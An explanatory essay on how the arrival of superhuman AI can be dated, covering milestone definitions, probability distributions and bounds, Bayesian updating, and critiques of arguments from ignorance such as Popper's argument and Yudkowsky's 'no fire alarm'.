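# Can the arrival of superhuman AI be dated? Bounds, ignorance and calibration in AI timelines

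## What is being forecast, and what it means to bound a date

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Current timelines differ by decades. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI good enough to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) put AI that outperforms most professionals at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Whether any evidence can narrow that range depends partly on which level of ability each forecaster is dating, and partly on what it means to set a limit on an unknown date.

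### Which level of ability

Superhuman AI is AI that is better than the best humans at the tasks in question, so its arrival can't be dated until someone names the tasks. Chess programs have been superhuman at chess for decades. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, the host asked why Lifland and his co-authors had written a scenario with superhuman AI in 2027. Lifland asked which kind, because "the answer changes depending on what milestone you're talking about".

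Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts a ladder of levels. Its definitions, from that interview, the November update and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), come to this:

| Level | Test |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | A leading AI company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would prefer automated AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI |
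| Top-expert-dominating AI | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Much better than the best humans at every cognitive task |

The two lower milestones concern AI companies because the group thinks progress could speed up sharply once AI does AI research. In 2025 the group defined these milestones by skill. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* required a system that does the job of the best human coder or researcher, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. The newer definitions depend on what a company would choose, a decision that takes speed, cost and error rates into account together.

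The best-known term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), means roughly an AI that can do almost any cognitive task as well as a human, but groups define it differently. The AI Futures Project uses AGI as a synonym for top-expert-dominating AI. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets a standard in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

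Even one person's forecast can differ by years from one capability level to another. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that in January 2026 Lifland gave even odds of top-expert-dominating AI by January 2035. Lifland's date for an automated coder was early 2032 before the AI Futures Project revised it in April.

Defining levels of AI capability loosely did little harm while all of them were far off. By late 2026, AI is much closer to some levels than to others. OpenAI has released AI solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with advances in geometry, cryptography and complexity. Yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed unaided only an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.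 The figure was 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), but researchers had also changed which tasks they gave the agents, so better delegation may explain part of the rise. Success also varied widely by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported a 75% failure rate on complex coding for inference, the running of finished models.

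Inventing new methods seems harder still. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked frontier models to devise a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts reached 15% of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. So whether superhuman AI exists in December 2026 depends on whether the term means AI that is superhuman at finding certain proofs, which exists, or at running a research project, which does not.

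### A boundary with no edge

Even a careful definition leaves a vague boundary. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain and superintelligence to the clear air above it. From the valley, hikers can distinguish "inside the cloud" from "above the cloud" well enough to plan for both. But as they climb, the haze thickens and later thins gradually, and they can't identify a single step at which they entered the cloud.

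The concepts are most useful when AI is far from meeting them and least useful when it is close, as it is now. A piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that current systems already count as AGI; Ord would set a higher standard but grants that the point is debatable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

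Vagueness of this kind matters little for a distant forecast. Suppose two reasonable readings of "AGI" come true three years apart. A forecaster who says "2050, give or take fifteen years" can ignore the difference, but for one who says "2028", the choice of reading may decide whether the forecast was right. A more precise test has problems too. Three forecasters in 2023 used the year when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. That sounds checkable, but the date depends on the last few jobs, and people may reserve some of those for humans for legal or personal reasons, whatever machines can do.

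### Spreading belief over dates

A forecaster who does not know the year can still say which years are likelier. Imagine a hundred counters, each worth one per cent, laid out along a calendar with more of them on the likelier years. The result is a probability distribution, and there are several ways to sum it up:

- The mode is the single year with the tallest pile.
- The median is the date with half the counters on each side, so that arrival is as likely before it as after.
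- The 80% interval runs from the date with ten counters before it to the date with ten counters after it.
- The mean is the average date, with each year weighted by its counters.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, publishes such distributions. The one for top-expert-dominating AI that Ord reported in March 2026 peaks in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030. The 80% interval runs from 2027 to some year after 2050. Ord also divided it by US presidential terms, which gives a fair idea of its shape:

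| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| Up to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| Later | 24% | |

The second period averages about nine counters a year, and the third about three. More than ten counters lie beyond 2050, which leaves fewer than fourteen for the fourteen years from 2037 to 2050, or less than one a year. Statisticians call this long, thin stretch of late dates a right tail.

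"2028", "2030" and "no idea" are all honest reports of this one forecast. The mode is 2028, but Kokotajlo thought arrival by then unlikely. The median is 2030, but nothing in the curve distinguishes that year. Ord imagines a clever policymaker concluding "no idea" after hearing that the date could be next year or six presidential terms away, with a one-in-five chance of falling outside even that range. He admits that the phrase conveys less than the curve does, but prefers it to "four years", which most listeners would take to mean three to five. The table supports his preference, because the stretch from three to five years after March 2026 lies wholly inside the second period and so has a probability of at most 35%.

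The tail is long partly because arrival cannot come before the present but can slip without limit, and partly because the inputs to progress cannot keep growing as fast as they do now. In the AXRP interview, Lifland pointed out that this is true of investment, chip production and research staff, so each further step will take longer if AI has not automated much of the work within a few years. Suppose, for illustration, that a milestone needs four more tenfold increases in effective compute (the computing power used in training, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms), give or take two, and that the first three increases take a year each and every later one takes four years. Then two increases take two years, four take seven, and six take fifteen. Uncertainty that was symmetric in compute becomes lopsided in time, extending five years before the central estimate and eight years after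 it. For this reason, the AI Futures Project warns that if progress disappoints, its forecasters might become less confident of the date as well as moving it back.

A forecast that gives any probability to "never" has no mean date, because an average needs a year for every outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which leaves 20% for later or never. Even if "never" is ruled out, the mean depends heavily on how late that 20% falls. Suppose the 80% averages out at 2050. The mean is then 2070 if the other 20% falls in 2150, and 2240 if it falls in 3000.

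The median survives, since it depends only on how many counters lie on each side, but "never" still moves it. The panel's 2050 holds only for the cases where AGI comes before 2100. On the same condition the experts gave 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 yields 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts even odds somewhere around 2057. (This is rough, because it combines the middle answers to separate questions.)

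### Why *AI 2027* has 2027 in its title

Confusing the mode with the median has already misled newspaper readers. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence within about a year. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when drafting began in January 2024. When the story was published in April 2025, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The team kept 2027 because it was still their most likely single year and because changing the date would have required a lot of rewriting. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander told readers to think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one-in-five chance of things going at least that fast.

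Later, several newspapers reported that the authors had postponed their prediction. As the AI Futures Project complained, the newspapers had compared the old modal year with newer figures based on medians. Kokotajlo's median did move, from 2028 to December 2030.

A forecast written as a step-by-step story also tends to give too early a date, whatever its authors' temperament. Suppose there are three stages, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking three. A story that uses the more likely outcome at each stage ends after three years. The chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 22%, and the median is five years. Lifland described a related problem on AXRP: a story built from the most likely events leaves out an upheaval that has a 3% chance of happening each month, though it is slightly more likely than not to happen within two years.

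### Hard and soft bounds

A bound on a date can be early ("not before") or late ("not after"). A hard bound rules out every date beyond it, while a soft bound means only that those dates are unlikely. The two ends of an 80% interval, for example, are soft bounds, with a 10% chance that the date falls beyond each.

A lower bound on the arrival date needs a necessary condition that nobody can meet before that date. A hard bound requires proof both that the condition is necessary and that nobody can meet it in time. If someone showed that no program can match top experts on less than a certain amount of computing power, and that the world's chip factories cannot deliver that amount before 2035, then superhuman AI could not arrive before 2035. Nobody has shown the first of these. The evidence from late 2026 supports softer claims. Agents that fail at more than half of two-to-four-hour research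 tasks are unlikely to replace a company's researchers next month. The same evidence does little to support a lower bound several years away, because the success rate doubled between March and October.

An upper bound needs a sufficient condition, meaning a method that is sure to work and people who are sure to carry it out by the date. A hard upper bound seems unattainable, because a war or a ban could stop the work even if engineers had such a method. Soft upper bounds are common. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in February 2025 that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come "almost certainly no later than 2030" (quoted by Ord). But Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of short timelines, left about half the probability after 2030 for a comparable level of ability. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research institute Epoch AI, gave 2045 as his median date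 for the full automation of remote work, which leaves half the probability after that.

Forecasters sometimes loosen a bound because they distrust their own model. The AI Futures model gave an automated coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. In Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead thought this too confident, partly because of factors that nobody had yet considered. He cut the figures to 60% and 80%, which roughly doubles the chance of arrival after January 2035.

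A bound on the date of one level of AI can also bound the date of another. AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task can also write software, so if it is cheap enough to run, the automated coder arrives no later than top-expert-dominating AI. A lower bound for the coder is therefore also a lower bound for the higher level, and an upper bound for the higher level is also an upper bound for the coder. The reverse inferences fail because the coder could arrive first.

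### How evidence moves the odds

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4:

*new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)*

The AI Futures Project gives the example of researchers at AI companies, some of whom expect an automated coder by 2029. If none of them did, that would be a good reason to doubt the date, so the fact that some do must count at least a little in its favour. To use invented numbers, if the chance of hearing such predictions were 99% when the coder is coming by 2029 and 80% when it is not, hearing them would raise a 50% probability to 55%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.24. The chance of hearing no such predictions would be 1% and 20% respectively, a ratio of one to twenty, so hearing none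 would lower a 50% probability to below 5%. The predictions are weak evidence because researchers would probably make them whether or not the coder was coming by 2029.

A surprise can be much stronger evidence. In August 2026 even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November. Lifland and colleagues then read a METR assessment as implying a speed-up of that size at Anthropic. If the prior (the probability before this evidence) of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 is 20%, and the speed-up had a 15% chance if one will arrive by then and a 1% chance if not, its overall chance was 3.8%, close to the group's figure. Seeing the speed-up then multiplies the odds of such a researcher by 15, from 1 to 4 up to 15 to 4, which raises the probability from 20% to 79%.

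However, the group saw only an estimate of a speed-up. METR did not run a controlled experiment, and according to The Rundown AI, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. If there is a 5% chance of getting such an estimate when no such speed-up exists, the ratio falls from 15 to about 3.2 and the new probability is 45%, so even this small allowance for measurement error removes more than half of the rise.

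### What is feasible and what will happen

A forecast can estimate how soon engineers could build a system or how soon they will. Until August 2026, it was unclear which of these the AI Futures Project was forecasting, because its supplementary notes implied that it allowed for slowdowns while some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. Since the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the project has assumed that work goes as fast as is technically feasible, and the November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 holds only if no substantial deliberate slowdown occurs.

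That condition may well fail. Lifland and colleagues themselves call for a pause, and Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's chief scientist wanted a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. If governments halt the work in 2027 and no such AI appears, the forecast will have been neither right nor wrong. To forecast what will actually happen, a reader must also estimate how likely a slowdown is and how it would change the chance of arrival. For example, if the chance of arrival is 60% at full speed and 10% under a slowdown, and a slowdown has a 25% chance of happening, the overall chance is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%. A lower bound on the feasible date also holds for the actual date, but an upper bound does not, because a deliberate slowdown can only delay arrival.

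The Forecasting Research Institute's question has no such condition. It also requires a commercial product, a limit on cost and the agreement of most of the panel, all of which push the date later. Its experts' answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, while Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI, a higher level of skill, will arrive before 2028. Differences in wording and conditions can hardly explain all of that gap. The experts answered in April and May 2026, months before METR's assessment, so some of the gap may reflect news they had not seen. The rest is disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

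## Arguments from ignorance about when superhuman AI will come

An argument from ignorance draws a conclusion from the fact that nobody knows something or that nobody has proved it. Four such arguments are common in discussions of when AI will surpass the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, where forecasts differ by decades. Each needs a further premise, usually unstated, to reach a conclusion about the date.

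| Starting claim | Unstated premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows when this AI will arrive | Events that nobody can date are far off, or safe to ignore | It is far off, or safe to ignore |
| Nobody has seen a sign that it is near | If it were near, there would be signs | It is not near |
| It depends on discoveries that nobody has made | Nobody can predict anything that depends on future discoveries | Nobody can give it a date |
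| Nobody can rule out its arrival next year | Whatever nobody can rule out is fairly likely | It may well come soon |

### "Nobody knows, so it is far off"

"Nobody knows when" can mean that nobody knows the year, or that nobody has any information about the date. The first claim is true, but it is compatible with forecasting. Kokotajlo doesn't know the year, but he still considers some years much more likely than others. The second claim doesn't support the conclusion that superhuman AI is far off, because a person with no information has no more reason to call the date distant than close.

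The unstated premise also has well-known counterexamples. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was still fifty years away, but they flew in 1903. This example appears in *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence.

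Scott Alexander calls this kind of reasoning the safe uncertainty fallacy. His 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* summarizes it as the argument that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He thinks people reasoned this way about AI timelines for years, until AI moved faster than most of them had expected. He points out that when nobody has any idea when something will happen, it sometimes happens soon.

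Alexander was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, whose position is more careful than the label suggests. In his Marginal Revolution essay, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), Cowen thought that most living Americans had never experienced radical technological change and that AI was about to bring it. He was agnostic about what would follow, and did not claim that powerful AI was far away. He argued that nobody at the start of printing or of the fossil-fuel era foresaw where it would lead, and that nobody can foresee the medium-term or long-term effects of AI. He concluded that every specific scenario, including human extinction, is unlikely. He also suspected that people are biased towards gloom because destruction is easier to describe than a complicated world that holds together. He nevertheless supported work on alignment, the effort to make AI behave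 as people intend, and had funded some of it. He argued for pressing ahead on the grounds that the old stability was ending anyway, that cheap intelligence would bring great benefits, and that waiting might let China take the lead.

Alexander's summary, "Therefore, it'll be fine", leaves out part of Cowen's argument. Cowen's recommendation depends on the benefits and the lack of a stable alternative as well as on uncertainty. But the criticism is fair when applied to his treatment of extinction. Calling every scenario "distant" gives each one a low probability, which takes information, even though it sounds like an admission of ignorance. Cowen's essay gives no figure, and Alexander, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, asked whether Cowen's "distant possibility" meant 33%, 5% or 1%.

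Alexander tried to supply the missing step in three ways, each of which has a counterpart for dates. He first argued from base rates that, because no invention has ever killed everyone, without strong evidence people should expect that none will. A forecaster might likewise point out that superhuman AI has not arrived in any year so far. But base rates can support either side, and choosing between them takes a further argument. About a hundred major inventions have left humanity alive, while by Alexander's count, a more intelligent successor species has wiped out its predecessor in about a dozen cases.

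He then tried counting outcomes. If a hundred things could happen and extinction is one of them, its chance might seem to be 1%. Alexander imagines an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. By this method, anyone could make the chance of an attack as small as they liked by thinking up more harmless reasons for the trip. With dates, the result depends just as much on how finely the forecaster divides the calendar.

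His last attempt was a rule that anything unproven has a probability of zero. He recalls that early in the covid pandemic, doctors who found no studies of whether the virus spread between people reassured the public that there was no evidence it did, even though there was also no evidence that it didn't.

People can make the same inference from a flawed forecast. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report estimated how much computing power AGI would need and centred its arrival on the 2050s. As Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), many critics reasoned that since the model might be wrong, there was no need to worry. The model was wrong, but its dates were too late, because algorithms improved much faster than Cotra had assumed. A successor to the model gives 2030 with updated inputs. Showing that a forecast is unreliable widens the range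 of dates at both ends, unless the critic can also show the direction of the error or has a separate reason to start from a late date.

Even if superhuman AI is far off, it does not follow that it is safe to ignore, because that also depends on how long preparation takes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the situation to an alien landing. If astronomers knew that aliens would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it now. An uncertain date gives even less reason to ignore the landing, because the aliens might arrive before preparations could be finished.

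### "There is no sign of it, so it is not near"

Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and AI* summarises a talk in which the physicist David Deutsch said that AGI is inevitable but very hard, and that there was no sign that it was imminent. Failing to find signs of something is evidence against it when a search would probably have found them, and Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence.

Suppose the prior for AI of this kind within five years is 20%. Suppose also that signs would appear with probability 0.6 if it were that close and 0.2 if it were not. The chance of seeing no sign is then 0.4 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, so the absence of signs halves the odds, from 1 to 4 down to 1 to 8, and the probability falls to 11%. Changing the first of those figures changes the result a great deal:

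| Chance of a sign if AI is within five years | Chance of a sign otherwise | Probability after seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 1.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 20% |

In the top row, seeing no signs is almost proof that superhuman AI is far off. The third row could describe an outsider who would hear of only half the signs because companies keep their best work private. In the bottom row, signs are equally likely whether superhuman AI is near or far off, so seeing none doesn't change the probability that it is near.

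Anyone who lowers the probability when there are no signs must also raise it when one appears. With the figures 0.6 and 0.2, a sign would triple the odds and take the probability from 20% to 43%. Deutsch's talk shows how easy it is to do one without the other. He also said that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. If he is right, neither a run of impressive AI results nor a lack of them is evidence about when AGI will come. He would have to look for some other sign, such as a working theory of how minds create knowledge.

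If signs appear only shortly before superhuman AI arrives, their absence supports only a short lower bound. Suppose the 20% chance of arrival is spread evenly over the five years, and signs always first appear exactly one year before arrival. Seeing none now rules out arrival in the coming year, but raises the chance of arrival in the four years after that slightly, from 16% to 17%.

By late 2026 the starting claim is itself hard to defend, given the share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents now complete unaided. Whether that share is a sign of AGI depends on how much more likely it would be if AGI were near than if AGI were far off. People who agree on the share still disagree about how much more likely that is.

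### Smoke and fire alarms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, argued in 2017 that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. In five of eight groups with three students and no actors, nobody reacted, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. If students in these groups had behaved as they did alone, at least one of the three would have reported the smoke 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³).

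Yudkowsky's explanation is that each person hides their own alarm and takes the others' calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. When a fire alarm sounds, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. This works even though most alarms are false and smoke under a door is better evidence of fire. He predicted that AI would have no such alarm before a working AGI, because every earlier sign would be open to argument, and that people waiting for a clear sign would wait too long.

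Yudkowsky's historical evidence was two mistaken predictions, Wright's estimate of fifty years and one by Enrico Fermi. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Both men were leaders in their fields. Yudkowsky argued that people outside the leading project will see even less of what is coming, since progress depends on whoever knows most. He also argued that the difficulty of today's work is a poor guide to when AI will arrive, because tools improve. He reckoned that a graduate student in 2017 could do in a week anything the whole research community could do with neural networks about five years earlier.

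Yudkowsky puts expert opinion in the bottom row of the table above. He argues that experts say "decades away" both when a technology is decades away and when it is two years away, so their saying it should not change anyone's estimate. This argument weakens the case for being confident that AGI is distant, but it doesn't support the claim that AGI is near. Yudkowsky acknowledged that people who said "fifty years" were sometimes right.

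But two examples cannot show how often experts make the mistake, and Yudkowsky picked cases in which a breakthrough surprised the people who made it. MIRI sets Wright's remark beside an opposite case, fusion power, which has been "twenty years away" for fifty years. In the same statement, MIRI contrasts AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that came surprisingly early, with self-driving cars, whose rare failures engineers have been surprisingly slow to fix.

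A fair test would need a list of technologies chosen without regard to how each turned out. Suppose the list has a hundred technologies, ten of them within five years of arrival, and experts say "decades" about eight of those ten and about 85 of the other ninety. That would produce eight stories like Wright's, even though 85 of the 93 forecasts were right. Yudkowsky would still have a point, because the forecasts would carry almost no information. Hearing "decades" would lower the chance of arrival within five years only from 10% to 9%. Fermi's forecast was not clearly a mistake. He gave a 10% chance that a chain reaction was possible, and one in ten of the things a well-calibrated forecaster gives that chance will turn out true.

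Yudkowsky also argued that people who confidently say AGI is far off have no model of AI progress behind the claim. At a conference where most of a panel of eminent researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years. He reasoned that anyone with a model good enough to say what is impossible in ten years should easily be able to name something impossible in two. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them, and the other named a score of 80–90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best score at the time was 50–60%, and not long afterwards a program reached about 70%. MIRI now lists these puzzles among the challenges that AI has overcome.

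He also pointed to a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers published in 2017. Some were asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, and they gave a 50% chance of this within 44 years. Others were asked the same about every *occupation*, and they gave a 50% chance within 121 years. The order of the questions may explain some of the gap. The second group had first estimated dates for particular jobs, and may have felt obliged to put "all occupations" later than the last of them.

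The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that there would be no alarm but thought Yudkowsky had been unfair to the panel. In his view, a silence followed by two tentative answers is how people behave when they are thinking. He argued that even a researcher with a perfect model would need time to answer such a question, because they would have to decide whether "very confident" meant 90% or 99%, search for the *least* impressive feat that qualified, and consider that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was in the room and might set his staff to work on whatever they named. A wrong answer would also be embarrassing, and a suitably cautious one would sound timid.

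Mowshowitz also denied that long-range forecasts need short-range ones. Someone who believes that the remaining problems get exponentially harder, or that AGI needs a kind of thought that machine learning will never produce, could expect a wait of decades without being able to name one thing that AI will not do by next year. Climate scientists similarly forecast warming without forecasting next month's weather. But if surprising successes would not shorten such a forecast, a lack of them is no reason to lengthen it, so the forecaster can no longer use "there is no sign of it" as an argument.

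Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, criticized the fire alarm metaphor. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm was ringing too, and people sitting among calm actors still stayed where they were. Grace thinks alarms work mostly because they alert people who have not noticed a fire, make an unbearable noise, and signal that some authority has told everyone to leave. Concern about the ozone layer, recombinant DNA and climate change grew without anything like an alarm, as a few people took ambiguous evidence seriously and persuaded others.

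Grace is also not sure that the experiment reveals a bias. Students who stayed put said they had taken the smoke for steam or smog, and there was in fact no fire. Perhaps people who are alone are too easily alarmed. Grace expects evidence about AI to keep accumulating, and advises people to assess it as it arrives while correcting for social pressure to seem relaxed. That puts her somewhere in the middle of the table, because she treats both signs and their absence as moderately informative.

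Events since 2017 partly support both accounts. Yudkowsky expected that shortly before AGI, doubters would still be pointing out that no AI wrote computer-science papers or could hold a truly sensible conversation. AI now converses well and has proved open conjectures in theoretical computer science, but people still disagree about when AGI will arrive. The online explainer *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* similarly notes that AI has passed older benchmarks without most people concluding that AGI was imminent.

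But opinion has not stood still, and Yudkowsky had thought it probably would until "very near the end". Alexander describes the mainstream range in 2026 as running from the late 2020s to the 2040s, well ahead of Cotra's estimate of 2020. The release of ChatGPT, according to the same explainer, raised public awareness and brought much more work on AI safety. People changed their minds by degrees, as Grace described. (If AGI arrives in the next year or two, Yudkowsky could reply that this *is* very near the end.)

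The no-sign argument would be easier to judge if people said in advance what would count as a sign. *AI Fire Alarm Scenarios* tries to do this. It defines an alarm as something that makes 90% of AI researchers sound more worried than the writer Brian Christian did at the time, and gives a probability for each way this could happen. It also gives a 25% chance that there will be neither an alarm nor an interesting explanation for the lack of one. The author had no defence for any of these figures.

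### "Nobody can predict new knowledge"

The philosopher of science Karl Popper aimed this argument at Marx and others who believed they had found laws of history. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, takes it from the preface to Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism*, where it has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
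2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history to match theoretical physics.
5. So historicism, the search for such a theory, fails.

The argument depends on the second step, which Popper defends by saying that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". McDonough illustrates it with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he could not have known what later generations would learn about producing food.

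The argument seems to apply especially well to superhuman AI, which may well need ideas that nobody has yet had. Deutsch's stronger version is a bigger problem for timelines. The website noah's notes quotes him as holding that no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" where new knowledge will make a significant difference. If he is right, a forecast that gives superhuman AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 is no better founded than a confident forecast that it will arrive in 2030.

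Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* finds the flaw in the second step. If "future knowledge" means whatever people will know later but do not know now, then nobody has it now, by definition. This does not show that every prediction about future discoveries must fail, because anything predicted successfully would not count as future knowledge. The article compares the argument to a professor telling a class that they are bound to miss some exam questions, since nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. That reason is true by definition, but it does not show that the exam contains any questions the students cannot answer.

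The argument is right only that nobody can state the content of a discovery before making it. People can sometimes predict that a discovery will happen. The same article notes that at the start of the twentieth century some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set. Rates are often predictable too. Drug companies plan on the basis that roughly one in ten drugs entering human trials will win approval, although the trials are meant to find out whether a given drug works.

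A twenty-sided die shows how this can yield probabilities over dates. Someone who rolls it until a 1 comes up cannot know in advance which roll will succeed. Before every roll, including the successful one, they should expect to need twenty more. They can still say that the chance of a 1 within the next twenty rolls is 64%. Discoveries are less regular than die rolls, and anyone forecasting them has to estimate a rate and defend it. This makes forecasting difficult in practice, but it does not establish the impossibility that Popper and Deutsch claimed.

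Popper accepted predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. Many AI forecasts take that form, including the AI Futures Project's, which is conditional on nobody deliberately slowing the work down. Popper's argument is also weaker the more AI progress comes from added computing power rather than new ideas. Yudkowsky had expected some shift in methods to make Cotra's calculation obsolete, but as Alexander notes in his review of Cotra's report, none had come by early 2026, and progress had mostly followed measurable trends. If those trends end before AI reaches a superhuman level, Popper's objection will regain some of its strength.

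Few people who use the argument apply it consistently. If nobody can put a probability on when AGI will arrive, nobody can say that it is far off or that it will arrive at all. When Deutsch says that AGI is inevitable, he is predicting a discovery whose content he does not know.

### "Nobody can rule it out, so it may be soon"

This argument is persuasive because "may" is ambiguous. If "it may be soon" means only that the chance is above zero, the conclusion is true but adds nothing to the premise. If it means that the chance is large enough to plan around, the argument needs an estimate of that chance. Being unable to rule out an early arrival doesn't provide one, since the chance could still be one in ten or one in ten million.

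The argument gives implausible results if it assigns a high probability to whatever nobody can rule out. Nobody can rule out a commercial fusion plant or a room-temperature superconductor next year. Suppose someone lists twenty such unachieved technologies and gives each a 10% chance every year for this reason alone. They should expect two to arrive in the first year. If the chances were independent, the probability that none arrived in ten years would be 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. In reality, few or none of the technologies on such lists often arrive within ten years, so the probability of a technology that nobody can rule out must usually be much less than 10% a year.

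Alexander suggests assigning a probability of 50% to a statement one knows nothing about, such as "bloxors are greeblic". That rule does not work for dates, because giving 50% to arrival by 2030 and 50% to arrival by 2040 would leave no chance of arrival in the 2030s.

In an Effective Altruism Forum post, Ben Garfinkel similarly noted that the threats to human survival that most worry people in the field tend to be the hardest to analyse. He thinks it is reasonable, on first hearing of such a threat, to give it something like a 10% chance of ending in disaster. This figure mostly reflects how little anyone has worked out, so it should change quickly once there is something to examine. It is also the chance that a disaster will *ever* happen, and the same ignorance would justify a much lower probability for any particular year.

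MIRI concedes that no observation or theory rules out superintelligence within the next year, and that none rules out a long stall in which large language models stop improving and researchers flounder. Yet its staff would be surprised if superintelligence took more than twenty years, but not if it took two or five. Since neither outcome can be ruled out, the preference for short dates must have some other basis. MIRI says it has no formal method for calculating a year, but it offers several pieces of evidence.

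One argument that superhuman AI could come soon is that AI can now do image recognition, translation, programming and Go, all of which researchers gave twenty years ago as reasons to think superintelligence distant. This discredits those reasons for expecting a long wait, but it doesn't show how much is left to do, and MIRI itself describes what is left as mostly "intangibles". Another argument is that ability may jump at certain thresholds, as it seems to have done between chimpanzees and humans, and might do again once AI can improve itself. This makes a sudden arrival more plausible, but it is weak evidence that a threshold is close, since nobody knows where the thresholds are. MIRI also mentions that the heads of AI companies speak of five or ten years, but gives this little weight because they have products to sell.

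The scale of the effort is better evidence. Tens of thousands of researchers and engineers are at work, with tens of billions of dollars behind them, and if current methods stall they will look for others. Yudkowsky's guess is that superintelligence needs between zero and two more innovations as important as the transformer, the design behind systems like ChatGPT. Combined with a rate, that guess yields a forecast. Suppose that such innovations arrive at random, at a steady average pace, and that superintelligence follows as soon as the last one is in place. The chance that it takes more than twenty years is then:

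| Average gap between innovations | One still needed | Two still needed | Five still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2% | 9% | 63% |
| 10 years | 14% | 41% | 95% |

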